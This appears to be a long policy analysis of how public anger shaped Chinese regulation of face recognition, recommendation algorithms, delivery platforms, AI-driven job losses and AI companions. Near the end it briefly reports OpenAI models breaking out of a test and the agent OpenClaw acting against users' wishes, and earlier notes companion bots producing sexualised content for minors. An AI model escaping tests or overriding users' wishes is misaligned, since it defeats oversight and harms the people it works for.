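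The face-swapping app ZAO, which put users' faces into famous film scenes, became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its launch in August 2019. Users then found that its terms gave the company free, permanent and irrevocable rights to whatever they uploaded. They posted a flood of angry reviews, and the company apologised and removed the clause. In November the CAC issued rules requiring clear labels on fake video and audio made with deep learning. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, thinks these rules were probably a hurried response to the outcry. They addressed only part of it, because labelling doesn't stop a company from keeping images of users' faces.

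Guo Bing, a law professor in Hangzhou, had an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park and used his fingerprint to enter. In October 2019 the park told pass holders that they had to register their faces, and Guo sued. A district court ruled in November 2020 that the park had broken its contract with him, awarded him 1,038 yuan and ordered the park to delete his face data. In April 2021 an appeal court ordered the park to delete his fingerprints too. Neither court stopped the park from scanning other visitors, but the case received a lot of coverage.

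People also complained about face scans where they lived. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote to her neighbourhood committee to object to face scans at the entrance to her housing compound, and the committee made them optional. Scanners spread further during the pandemic because they needed no contact. In July 2020 Xinhua reported that online sellers were offering people's face data for as little as 0.5 yuan per face, and a hashtag citing the price trended on Weibo.

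In November 2020 a video spread showing a man wearing a motorcycle helmet to view flats. Developers often gave discounts to buyers who came through an agent, but buyers could lose the discount if sales office cameras recognised them from an earlier visit alone. Some buyers therefore covered their faces, which made a hidden practice easy for the public to understand.

On 15 March 2021, CCTV's annual consumer rights programme showed that shops, including some selling Kohler bathrooms, were secretly recording customers' faces. People's Daily later described such a system at a home improvement company. Once a camera had recorded a customer in one shop, the company could tell which of its other shops that person visited, how often, and how they bargained.

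### What the face recognition rules require

The Supreme People's Court published an interpretation, which binds judges, on 28 July 2021. It took effect four days later and covers civil cases about face recognition:

- **Businesses:** Under Article 2, a hotel, shop, bank or similar business that scans faces unlawfully violates its customers' rights.
- **Forced consent:** Under Article 4, a company cannot rely on consent that it obtained by refusing to serve people who said no, unless the service really needs face data.
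- **Housing:** Under Article 10, residents can ask a court for a reasonable alternative if a property manager makes face scans the only way in.

The interpretation applies only to disputes between private parties. Article 5 also protects organisations from liability if they scan faces in response to a public health emergency, or in public places to maintain public security under state rules.

China passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. The law classes face data as sensitive, so a company that uses it must generally have a specific purpose, a real need and the person's separate consent, meaning consent to that use alone. Article 26 allows face recognition cameras in public places only where public security requires them, and any other use of the images needs separate consent.

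The law also covers state bodies, but they don't need consent to process data for their legal duties. They don't have to tell people about it if that would obstruct those duties. When a state body breaks the law, a higher or designated authority orders it to correct the problem. *China's emerging data protection framework* (Creemers, 2022) concludes that the law places no meaningful constraints on the state's collection and use of data.

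The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued jointly with the police ministry, took effect on 1 June 2025 and set more detailed rules. Under Article 10, face recognition must not be the only way to verify identity if another method would work as well, and people who refuse a scan must have a convenient alternative. Article 12 bans companies from tricking or pressuring people into a scan. Article 13 repeats the public security test for cameras in public places and bans them in hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets.

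These measures also contain large exceptions. Article 2 exempts research and the training of algorithms, so a company can develop face recognition without following them, although the 2021 law still applies. Other national rules on verifying identity override Article 10, so the existing requirement to scan the face of anyone who takes out a new mobile number, for example, could continue.

The CAC had published a stricter draft in August 2023. The law firm Baker McKenzie says that some of the later changes were meant to avoid restricting the technology too much. The draft required organisations that stored more than 10,000 people's faces to register with the authorities, but the final measures raised the threshold to 100,000. The final measures also added an exemption for research and training.

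### Enforcement against cameras and apps

In September 2026 the CAC publicised a case against a property company in Chongqing. The company had installed more than ten cameras, stored over 5,000 records of customers' faces and used them to match customers with estate agents. Buyers had worn helmets to try to avoid much the same practice nearly six years earlier. The local regulator warned and fined the company and ordered it to correct the problem.

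*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes this as the first publicly reported case HexCode had seen that directly involves Article 26, which had been in force for almost five years. There may have been earlier cases that regulators did not publicise. The company had far too few records to have to register under the 2025 measures, so regulators would not have learned about its cameras through registration.

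Regulators act against apps much more often than against cameras in sales offices. In a campaign that began in April 2026, they penalised more than 400 apps and software kits over their handling of personal information and told more than 4,000 to fix problems, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026). Inspectors can download an app without leaving their desks, but they have to visit a sales office to find its cameras.

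### How the algorithm rules began

The rules on recommendation algorithms started with the party's concern about news rather than with complaints from the public. By 2016 China's most popular news app was ByteDance's Toutiao, which used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. That December the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. People's Daily responded that algorithms made editors even more necessary. In September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, and in April 2018 the CAC had downloads of Toutiao blocked for three weeks.

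Sheehan argues that the party's main problem was control. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for giving a story prominence, but Toutiao let software make that decision. In December 2020, the party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms among the subjects that needed new laws. By then, two other groups also had complaints about algorithms.

### Delivery riders

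In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", an investigation of Meituan and Ele.me, which together controlled about 98% of food delivery. Their algorithms assigned orders, set deadlines and helped determine pay. As the companies competed, deadlines became shorter, and riders ran red lights or rode against traffic to avoid fines. One rider told Renwu that he had seen another rider killed by a bus at a junction. The app offered him a new order at that moment, and he did not stop, because the order he was carrying was late.

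Renwu belongs to a state-owned publisher but has a reputation for bold reporting. The article received more than 3 million views on Weibo within a month, according to *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022). The companies responded the day after the article appeared. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of flexibility, while Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait five minutes longer. Many people objected that the button made customers responsible for a problem the company had caused.

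In July 2021 seven agencies told delivery platforms to set riders' targets with a "moderate algorithm" (算法取中) instead of "the strictest algorithm". They also asked platforms to make sure riders earned at least the minimum wage.

### Higher prices for loyal customers

Chinese consumers call the use of data to charge regular customers more 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regulars". The phrase became popular in 2018, as people compared the prices that travel and taxi apps showed on different phones. In a survey published by the Beijing Consumers Association in March 2019, 88% of respondents thought the practice was common and 57% said it had happened to them.

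In December 2020 a Meituan customer wrote that his delivery fee for a nearby restaurant had risen from 2 to 6 yuan after he paid for membership. Meituan blamed an outdated location stored on his phone. Outsiders usually cannot tell who is right in such disputes, because delivery fees also vary with distance, demand and discounts for new customers.

Lawmakers had already begun to respond with the E-Commerce Law, which since January 2019 had required companies that personalise search results to offer an option that does not use personal characteristics. Early drafts of the Personal Information Protection Law required only that automated decisions be fair, but the final text also banned unreasonable differences in price.

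### Which article answers which complaint

The CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021. The final provisions, which three other agencies also signed, took effect on 1 March 2022.

| Complaint | Who made it | Article | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms promote stories the party would not choose | Party and state media | 6 and 11 | Promote "mainstream" values and let staff intervene in lists of top searches |
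| Large platforms use algorithms against competitors | Market regulator | 15 | Avoid monopolistic and unfair practices |
| Users cannot escape personalised feeds | Users and state media | 17 | Offer an off switch, let users delete the labels used to profile them, and explain decisions that seriously affect them |
| Delivery deadlines are dangerous and pay is low | Riders, Renwu and its readers | 20 | Protect pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay and hours |
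| Apps charge regular customers more | Consumers | 21 | Avoid unreasonable price differences based on customers' habits and preferences |

Companies must also file information with the CAC about their algorithms that can influence public opinion. The register of these filings later became one of the government's main tools for controlling generative AI.

Article 20 doesn't specify how much time a rider should get to travel three kilometres or how much rest is enough. Article 21 bans only "unreasonable" price differences, so companies can argue that a customer who paid more simply didn't get a discount. In November 2024, almost three years after the provisions took effect, the CAC and three other agencies began another campaign against addictive feeds, unfair pricing and overly short delivery deadlines, so officials evidently thought that all three problems remained.

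### What changed for riders

The companies changed their software. Meituan says in its public filing that its algorithm calculates four possible delivery times and shows the longest. An engineering manager at one of the two companies told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. But the filings are the companies' own accounts of how their systems work, and they do not report how many riders still have accidents.

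The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers* says that companies applied the 2021 guidance only narrowly and that delivery times kept shrinking. In a 2023 survey, about half of riders earned between 4,000 and 5,999 yuan a month. In September 2024, a rider in Hangzhou collapsed and died after working 18-hour days. His is a single case and may not represent conditions across the industry, but a system that protected rest would have stopped sending him orders.

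Guidelines from the party's Central Committee and the State Council, published in April 2026, go further. According to Xinhua's *China strengthens protection of rights, interests in new occupations* (2026), the guidelines cover 84 million people in jobs such as delivery and ride-hailing, and give them the right to be informed about, participate in and choose the rules that algorithms follow. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026) adds that platforms must consult unions and workers' representatives when setting pay and estimated task times, and must have their algorithms audited regularly. The Next Web reports that companies must also agree on maximum hours with these representatives, and that apps must stop sending orders to workers who reach the limit.

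The text published by Xinhua (2026) is an opinion, which sets policy for officials, and says employment practices should become "progressively standardized" by 2027. The Next Web describes it as a binding mandate with a 2027 deadline, which is probably too strong. The opinion also sets a goal for party organisations to reach all these workers by the same year and guide them to "listen to and follow the Party". The official union will represent riders in talks about algorithms, but it cannot lead a strike if the talks fail.

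### Did the backlash cause the rules?

Public anger came before all of these protections, so timing alone cannot show whether it led to them. The evidence that it did is strongest when a rule closely matches a complaint, someone involved in writing the rule cites that complaint, and the other likely causes do not explain the rule.

| Protection | Evidence for public influence | Main alternative explanation | Likely public influence |
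|---|---|---|---|
| Riders' pay and rest (2021–22) | Close match, and advisers on the drafting credit the outcry | Campaign against technology companies | Strong |
| Court rules on shops and housing (2021) | Close match, and the court cited the same abuses | Officials may have encouraged the media coverage | Strong |
| Ban on unfair price differences (2021–22) | Close match and years of complaints | Campaign against technology companies | Moderate |
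| Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Officials present it as a response to public concern | Preparation began long before the backlash | Moderate on some details, weak on whether a law existed |
| Face recognition measures (2025) | Officials cited hotels and housing compounds | The 2021 law already called for such rules | Moderate |
| Controls on news feeds (2022) | Some users wanted an off switch | The party's control of content | Weak |

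The evidence that public backlash shaped the rules is strongest for delivery riders. Advisers who helped draft the algorithm provisions told Sheehan that the Renwu article and the reaction to it were the reason for the clause on workers. The CAC mainly regulates content, so it had no obvious reason of its own to address riders' rest. Protecting riders also conflicted with the delivery companies' interest in faster and cheaper service. The advisers are anonymous and may have simplified what happened, but the timing supports their account. The July guidance came ten months after the article, and the draft provisions followed in August.

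The government's campaign against technology companies also helped. Sheehan and Du think the article might have been too inflammatory to publish a few years earlier, when the government was promoting these companies. By late 2020 it wanted to reduce their power, and it later fined Meituan about $530 million for monopolistic behaviour. The campaign explains why officials were willing to act against the platforms, but not why they chose delivery deadlines. Riders' strikes had been increasing for years without leading to a comparable national rule, so their grievances alone were apparently not enough.

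Bureaucratic competition explains other parts of the same provisions. The article on monopolies appeared only in the final version, after the market regulator had become a signatory, and Sheehan attributes it to that agency. The ban on unfair price differences was already in the draft that the CAC issued alone, so the market regulator's signature cannot explain it. The CAC may instead have followed a similar ban that the legislature passed a week before the draft. No one involved in the drafting appears to have said publicly that consumer anger was decisive.

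The court's interpretation is the clearest case involving face recognition. Yang Wanming, a vice-president of the court, mentioned when presenting it that well-known shops had secretly scanned customers and that property managers had made face scans the only way in. CCTV, Lao and others had criticised these same practices. CCTV may have aired its programme to prepare the public for rules that officials had already decided on. But Guo, Lao and the home buyers had all complained before the broadcast, and none of them appears to have acted at the government's request.

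Public anger does less to explain why China passed a privacy law at all. According to Au and Wilhelm's *China's New Data Protection Law Won't Rein in State Surveillance*, the law had been in preparation for well over a decade when its first draft appeared in October 2020. That draft already restricted cameras in public places, so neither the helmet video nor the CCTV programme could have led to the restriction. Guo's lawsuit and the ZAO row came early enough to have had some influence.

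Jia still thinks public discontent was central to the law, because the usual alternatives leave too much unexplained. The law was hardly necessary to make people trust online shopping, since China's online retail market had overtaken America's by 2013 without strong privacy protection. Zhang Xinbao, a scholar who advised on the law, said its largest effect on companies would be high compliance costs. National security explains the limits on sending data abroad, but not a right to refuse a face scan at home. Jia concludes that leaders wanted people to see the central government as their protector against criminals, companies and careless local officials.

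Much of Jia's evidence comes from speeches, state media and official reports. Officials have reason to present any popular law as a response to the public, whatever their motive, so this evidence is weaker than the drafting advisers' account of the riders' clause. *Chinese Data Protection in Transition* (2022) describes growing public anger and action against monopolies as happening together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the law's restrictions on large platforms.

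Introducing the 2025 measures, a CAC official said that face recognition had "drawn significant public attention" (Wang 2025, *New Rules on Facial Recognition Released*). According to China Daily's *Facial recognition concerns addressed* (2025), the CAC said that the right to an alternative was aimed particularly at abuses in hotel check-ins and at the entrances to housing compounds. In the 2019 survey, 75% of respondents had asked for such an alternative, but they waited almost six years for it, and the final rules were looser than the draft. Public concern seems to have influenced which abuses the CAC addressed, while the wish to develop the technology limited how strictly it regulated them.

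The 2021 law treats all biometric data as sensitive, but voices, fingerprints and the way people walk appear to have no separate national regulation like the 2025 measures for face recognition. Companies could misuse these data too, but they caused much less public anger. This fits the idea that backlash led to the face recognition measures. However, face scanners are also more common, so officials might have regulated them first anyway.

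### What the backlash did not change

None of these rules gives people a practical way to refuse government surveillance. When Lao objected to a plan for face recognition in Beijing's subway, she wrote that her "real concern" was the risk that public authorities, rather than companies, would abuse her information. The later rules mostly address misuse by companies, which worried her less. They allow cameras in public places for public security, and the authorities decide what that requires.

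The public had some influence over local officials. In 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red Covid health codes to 1,317 people, which stopped them from travelling to protest about frozen bank deposits. The news caused widespread anger, and the authorities punished the officials responsible. A national legislative office has also declared that local rules letting traffic police search drivers' phones were unlawful. In both cases the central government could present itself as protecting people from local abuses without giving up any of its own powers.

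Some rules that protect people from companies also give the state a larger role. Article 11 of the 2025 measures encourages companies to verify identities through the national population database or the national digital identity system. This reduces the number of companies that store people's facial data, but makes companies rely more on government-run systems. From October 2026, new police regulations also extended inspections to companies that process personal information, according to *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026). The regulations are based partly on the Personal Information Protection Law.

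Public silence about state surveillance may reflect support for police cameras, but also fear or censorship. Complaints about shops and delivery apps reached a national audience partly because state media repeated them, and the state broadcaster CCTV is unlikely to publicize an exposé of police cameras. Jia argues that privacy law may even help the government keep its surveillance system, because people who feel protected from companies may be less critical of the state. Residents who don't want to scan their faces can now demand another way into their housing compound, but they have no similar right to avoid police cameras on the street.

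## Job fears, AI companions and policy since 2024

Shoppers and delivery riders blamed companies for specific abuses, and officials could act on those complaints without slowing the spread of AI. Fears of job loss are harder for them to address, because the government is urging companies to automate.

### The Wuhan robotaxi dispute

In 2022 Wuhan allowed the technology company Baidu to run driverless taxis. By mid-2024 a 10-kilometre trip in one of its Apollo Go cars could cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan for an ordinary ride-hailing car, according to Sixth Tone's *Baidu’s Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China*. Human drivers were already struggling. In May the city had warned that there were too many of them, and local officials said they averaged 13.2 orders a day, while a robotaxi could complete up to 20.

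In late June a Wuhan taxi company published an open letter accusing technology firms of taking drivers' "rice bowls". In Sheehan's translation, the company also wrote that technology was meant to improve life but had left people at the bottom without enough to eat.

On 7 July 2024, an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian. A Baidu representative told Liu (2024, *Baidu RoboTaxi Bumps Into Jaywalker*) that the person had run across the road as the lights turned green and the car began to move. Video was trending within hours, and the local argument spread nationwide. Many people sided with the company at first. ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China* cites a Shanghai newspaper's observation that most comments supported Baidu because the pedestrian had broken the law.

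The argument then moved to drivers' livelihoods. *自动驾驶出行服务的公众关切与研究展望*, a study of 1,809 popular comments on Weibo and TikTok, found that the main themes included the technology itself and the quality of the service as well as jobs. Some users liked the cheap rides.

The city replied within three days. TMTPost's *Wuhan Transport Bureau Says Driving Industry Remains Stable* (2024) reports that officials called the taxi trade stable and put the fleet at just over 400 cars, not the 1,000 that people were claiming online. At the end of July, Bloomberg's *China's Robotaxi Dreams Spark Economic Anxiety Over AI's Threat* (2024) reported more than 500 cars and plans for another 1,000 by year-end. But Xinhua's *China's burgeoning autonomous driving industry fuels robotaxi use, development* (2025) still put the fleet at "more than 400" in October 2024.

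These numbers might mean that Baidu quietly delayed its expansion after the row. They might also mean very little, because Xinhua counted only fully driverless cars and Baidu could have had technical or financial reasons to wait. No order to slow the rollout appears to be public.

Unlike the letter, the collision and the online argument, the rumoured drivers' strike left no public record. Sheehan could not confirm it but finds the story somewhat credible, because officials reacted so strongly to what otherwise looked like a brief social media row and because the party watches collective action closely. That is a reasonable guess, but Sheehan is inferring the strike from the reaction, which adds no evidence that it took place. Semafor reports the strike as fact but names no source.

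### What specialists came to worry about

In Sheehan's ranking exercise with about a dozen specialists, employment rose from sixth of seven AI risks in early 2024, before the Wuhan row, to second in early 2026. This fits what policy specialists told him about the row's effect on official thinking.

Catastrophic risk was also on the list, though Sheehan does not give its exact position. In 2026 it was one of the five risks far behind the top two. In 2024 only one risk ranked below job loss, so catastrophic risk was either last or ahead of job loss. The specialists' concern about catastrophe may therefore have fallen behind their concern about job loss by 2026, without necessarily declining.

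With about 12 participants, a risk can move several places in the ranking if two or three change their minds. Sheehan also warns of selection bias and notes that participants may not have given their real views. He does not say whether the same people took part both times. Even an accurate ranking could not separate the effect of Wuhan from the effect of the weak labour market, in which young people could not find work and many employees had their pay cut.

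Some of the concern may also have come from senior leaders. Sheehan repeats, with heavy caution, a rumour that the vice-premier He Lifeng became personally worried about AI and employment and commissioned a study. If so, officials might have acted without any public outcry.

### From risk assessments to a "buffer period"

Employment began to appear in major AI policy documents in the second half of 2025, a year after the Wuhan dispute.

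| Date | Document | What it added on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy | Assessments of the employment risks of AI applications |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | A blunt forecast of falling demand for traditional labour |
| Late 2025 | National standard on generative AI | Voluntary guidance on how to carry out the assessments |
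| January 2026 | Human resources ministry's pledge | A promise of policy documents and support for key industries |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | A commitment to address AI's effect on employment |
| June 2026 | State Council employment plan | Assessments for major policies and projects, and early warnings |
| July 2026 | Joint opinion of four central bodies | A system for assessing AI's effect on jobs |
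| October 2026 | Opinion of the State Council's General Office | Caution in labour-intensive industries, and a "buffer period" for workers |

The "AI+" plan is mainly a plan for using more AI. Its drafters put the risk assessments in a short passage, alongside an instruction to officials to steer innovation towards areas that create jobs. Sheehan expected nothing to come of the assessments, but within a couple of months a standards group had finalised guidance on how to assess a generative AI application. The guidance is general and companies can ignore it. However, Chinese regulators often start with a vague requirement and make it more precise over several years, as they did with labels for AI-generated content.

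The 2025 version of the safety framework changed the language on employment more than the policy. The 2024 version had said only that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment". The new version said that capital, technology and data were becoming more important to the economy while labour was losing value.

In late March 2026, two months after the human resources ministry promised documents on the subject, Sheehan could find nothing concrete. Then in July the ministry, the planning agency (NDRC), the industry ministry and the National Data Administration issued their joint opinion, which Jiemian reported. In September the industry ministry published a plan for AI in the software industry, which Yicai presented in a headline as a way to make the industry's growth "employment-friendly".

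The most important document came in October. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) counts 18 tasks in six areas. Many of them promote AI, including training courses, new occupations and support for start-ups. Three go further than earlier policy:

- **Pace:** Officials should favour AI in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. In labour-intensive industries they should be cautious about how widely, intensively and quickly companies introduce it.
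- **Notice:** The General Office encourages companies to try out an "unemployment buffer period" (失业缓冲期), in which they warn affected workers before a large rollout and help them move to other work.
- **Review:** Where an AI project needs market-access approval and could cause heavy job losses, officials should assess the employment risk during the same review.

The caution about pace echoes a 2024 paper on the Wuhan robotaxi dispute, *"堵"还是"促"* ("Block or promote"), in which two Shanghai scholars, Li Hanwei and Li Mengyuan, recommended controlling the speed of the rollout and supporting drivers who lost work. The paper shows that the idea was circulating among policy researchers soon after the dispute, though not that anyone in the State Council read it.

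Zhang Ying's *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026), a legal analysis in Internet Law Review, points out that little of this is compulsory. The General Office did not define a heavy job loss, explain how to measure one or set any penalty. A company that does not warn its staff breaks no new rule. Zhang Ying still expects the assessments to matter, because more detailed rules could make them a real condition of approval within a year or two. The analysis advises companies to start keeping records.

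The government also shows its fears in the full text of the opinion, where it adds AI-related job losses to the existing system for preventing large-scale unemployment and tells officials to prepare joint responses to labour disputes involving AI. Help for individuals is more modest. People who lose their jobs should get career advice, training and, if they are insured, their full unemployment benefit on time, but there is no new payment for workers displaced by AI.

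Some experts close to the government want it to do more. In Yicai's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Wei Qijia, a researcher at a centre under the NDRC, suggests regulating the use of AI to replace workers when it brings no matching benefit to society. Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University wants the social security system to give displaced workers a stable income while they look for new work. Xi's opposition to "welfarism" makes Liu's proposal difficult to adopt.

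### Can a company dismiss someone because of AI?

Chinese employers need a legal reason to dismiss a worker. One reason, in Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law, is a major change in the "objective circumstances" on which the contract was based. The change must make the contract impossible to perform, and the two sides must have failed to agree on a new one. In three published cases, companies argued that AI was such a change, and all three lost.

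| | Beijing | Hangzhou | Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2025 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Worker | Liu, who collected map data by hand | Zhou, who checked the output of AI models | Wei, a graphic designer |
| What the company did | Closed his department and dismissed him | Offered him a lower post, then dismissed him when he refused | Dismissed him with 41,000 yuan in severance |
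| Result | Unlawful dismissal, compensation | Unlawful dismissal, compensation | Unlawful dismissal, a further 35,000 yuan |

Liu had worked for his company since 2009. In early 2024 it switched to automated data collection, and at the end of the year it dismissed him. The arbitration panel applied a test from guidance by Beijing's high court and arbitration commission. Under that test, an event counts as a major change in objective circumstances only if the employer could neither foresee nor control it. Examples include a natural disaster or a change in the law that forces a factory to move. According to Beijing Daily, the panel saw the company's adoption of AI as its own choice, made to stay competitive, and found that dismissing Liu passed an ordinary business risk on to him.

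The company also failed to show that it had tried to negotiate a new contract. It went to court and lost twice, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

Zhou's employer did make an offer, so his case tested what counts as a fair one. Zhou joined the company in November 2022 and earned 25,000 yuan a month. When AI models took over his work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month, a 40% pay cut. He refused, and the company dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

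An arbitration panel, a district court and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court all ruled for Zhou. The intermediate court held that replacement by AI is not comparable to a merger or relocation, that the contract could still be performed, and that the pay cut made the offer of a new post unreasonable. The court added in a published article, quoted in Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), that the company was not in "operational difficulties". ChinaTalk puts the award at more than 260,000 yuan, presumably on top of the original offer, since the Hangzhou account says Zhou won additional compensation.

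Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) reports that the Hangzhou court advised companies to retrain staff or move them to suitable posts on reasonable terms. In a separate statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the court said companies also cannot unilaterally cut pay because of technological progress.

### How far the rulings reach

The rulings make AI-related dismissals more expensive, but they don't forbid companies to automate the work. Severance is normally one month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful dismissal doubles it. Someone with three years' service would get about six months' pay instead of three, and a company that can replace them with cheap software recovers the extra cost in three months. The penalty does more to deter companies from dismissing someone like Liu, with 15 years' service, than from dismissing the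 young workers who are most anxious about AI.

Employers also have lawful alternatives. Under Article 36, they can persuade a worker to leave by agreement. Article 41 allows collective redundancies because of major technological innovation, provided the company has first tried changing contracts, consulted its staff and reported its plan to the labour authorities. It generally applies when a company cuts at least 20 people or a tenth of its workforce. A company may therefore find it easier to justify dismissing a whole department because of AI than dismissing one person.

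The law offers workers little protection when a job still exists but needs fewer people. Zhang Ying gives the example of a team that once needed ten people and now needs three. Because the job still exists, the employer can dismiss the other seven for poor performance or as part of a reorganisation, and a court will mostly check whether it followed the correct procedure. Dismissal law also does nothing for a graduate who never gets hired, a freelance translator whose rates fall, or a Wuhan taxi driver who loses customers to Baidu but never worked for it.

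There is some disagreement about whether workers can use the legal protection they have. In Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), Guang Li, a specialist in Chinese labour law at Taylor Wessing, calls that protection stronger in some ways than Germany's. The sociologist Eli Friedman says in the same piece that the state has neither the capacity nor much interest in enforcing its own laws rigorously. A friend of Sheehan's told him that workers often bring such cases and win. Workers who win money may still struggle to find another job. Zhou is 35, an age at which many Chinese technology companies consider applicants too old.

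These rulings don't bind other courts, so their influence depends on whether other judges follow them. ChinaTalk explains that lower judges try to anticipate what the level above them wants. Courts in three major cities have reached similar results, so a judge elsewhere would need a good reason to decide differently.

The authorities chose to publicise Liu's case at a time when many people feared losing their jobs to AI. That fear probably explains the publicity better than it explains the law. The Labour Contract Law is much older than the current anxiety, and Beijing's guidance on "objective circumstances" dates from 30 April 2024, about two months before the Wuhan taxi company's letter. Liu might well have won without any public debate about AI.

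### Has any of this slowed the use of AI?

So far there is little sign of it. The share of industrial companies using AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC quoted by Chan and Fu. Large technology companies have cut or reorganised tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. The number of live-action short dramas made for phones fell by about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, as producers turned to generated video.

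Most of these figures predate the October opinion, which is the first document to call for caution about pace and is too recent to judge. Local officials may heed the caution where layoffs could cause protests. But they also have strong reasons not to, since the same document tells them to press ahead with the "AI+" plan, and a city that delays automation may lose investment to its neighbours. The leadership also has a long-term reason to want machines to do more of the work, because China's working-age population is shrinking.

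Sheehan suspects that the authorities see the dismissal rulings as a useful way to slow the transition and gain time. The extra time helps only if workers have other jobs to move into. JD.com plans to retrain 700,000 manual workers, which few other companies could afford to attempt, but Zhang Ying expects robot maintenance to provide only about 10,000 jobs.

Reassurance has continued alongside these measures. In November, days after the October opinion, Beijing Daily interviewed Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, who said there was no need to magnify anxiety about AI replacing workers because China's political system and growing service industries would help it cope. He also admitted that while the internet mainly connected people, AI's strength is replacing them.

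Concern about jobs has therefore most clearly affected how companies may dismiss people and what officials monitor. It has led to far more reassurance than financial support for displaced workers, and there is no good evidence yet that it has slowed AI adoption.

### AI companions

Public and official concern affected AI companions more directly. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator publicly ordered changes at Dream Island (筑梦岛), an app on which users chat with invented characters, after its bots generated sexualised content harmful to minors. After this case, state media shifted from praising virtual people to expressing concern for children.

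Courts also set limits on AI companions and on AI imitations of real people. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of another companion app, Alien Chat, to prison for producing obscene material for profit, because its characters had exchanged sexual messages with users. They appealed. According to ChinaTalk, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2024 that generating speech in someone's recognisable voice without specific consent can violate their rights. The court later ruled against the makers of a short drama who had used AI to put a well-known actor's face on a performer.

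In December 2025 the CAC published a draft for comment on "human-like interactive services", meaning AI that imitates a personality and engages users emotionally. The draft contained several rules for minors:

- A provider needed a guardian's explicit consent before offering a minor emotional companionship.
- Guardians could see a summary of how a child used the service, block particular characters, and limit time and spending.
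- If a user seemed to be a minor, the provider had to switch the account to a special mode, even if the user had not given their age. Users could appeal.

Other provisions required services to remind all users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user clearly spoke of suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The CAC also wanted to stop companies from imitating an elderly user's relatives. The Provisional Measures followed in 2026, and ChinaTalk confirms that they limit how minors can interact with AI companions.

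This sequence, from a harm with identifiable victims to court cases and then national rules, is close to what responsive authoritarianism predicts, but it is less clear that the public drove it. In its April 2023 draft on generative AI, two years before the Dream Island case, the CAC had already told companies to prevent excessive reliance on chatbots. Officials also had their own motive. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by Semafor, thinks they see companions as a "time sink" for young people who should be building the country's future.

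The people who cared most about AI companions, such as the Xiaohongshu users who tried to save theirs, often wanted the opposite of what the regulators did. Officials can accept parents' fears more easily than these users' attachment, because protecting children is popular and fits the government's plans.

Companies restricted or closed companion services as the rules came in, so in this case policy changed which AI products people could use. The economic cost was small because companion apps matter far less to growth than automation in factories and offices, and no ministry's plans depended on them.

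### Has fear of catastrophe ever come first?

There appears to be no documented case of public fear of extinction or loss of control helping to bring about a Chinese policy. Showing this would require evidence of public demand, such as a wave of posts, petitions or complaints, before officials announced their plans, and some sign that policymakers were responding to the public rather than to scientists or events abroad.

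The 2025 safety framework is the most obvious candidate, because it discusses loss of control and recommends circuit breakers. But scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi had been raising these dangers for years, and there is no record of a comparable public campaign. A few months after the framework appeared, the specialists in Sheehan's exercise were also much less worried about catastrophic risk than about jobs.

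A second possible response to public fear is the attention that officials gave to AI agents in the summer of 2026, but this was prompted by an accident in an American laboratory, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test. The People's Daily column about the accident probably introduced many readers to the danger, so it can hardly count as a response to their fear.

OpenClaw comes closest. Ordinary users complained that this AI agent had acted against their wishes, which was a small loss of control. Government agencies then warned their staff not to install it, and at least some of the official action came after the complaints. But the users were afraid of losing emails, files and money.

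Public fear may have influenced policy in ways outsiders cannot see, since the CAC does not publish the comments it receives and internal reports to leaders are secret. But this would require a good deal of public fear, and Corvino and Li found little among elite students.
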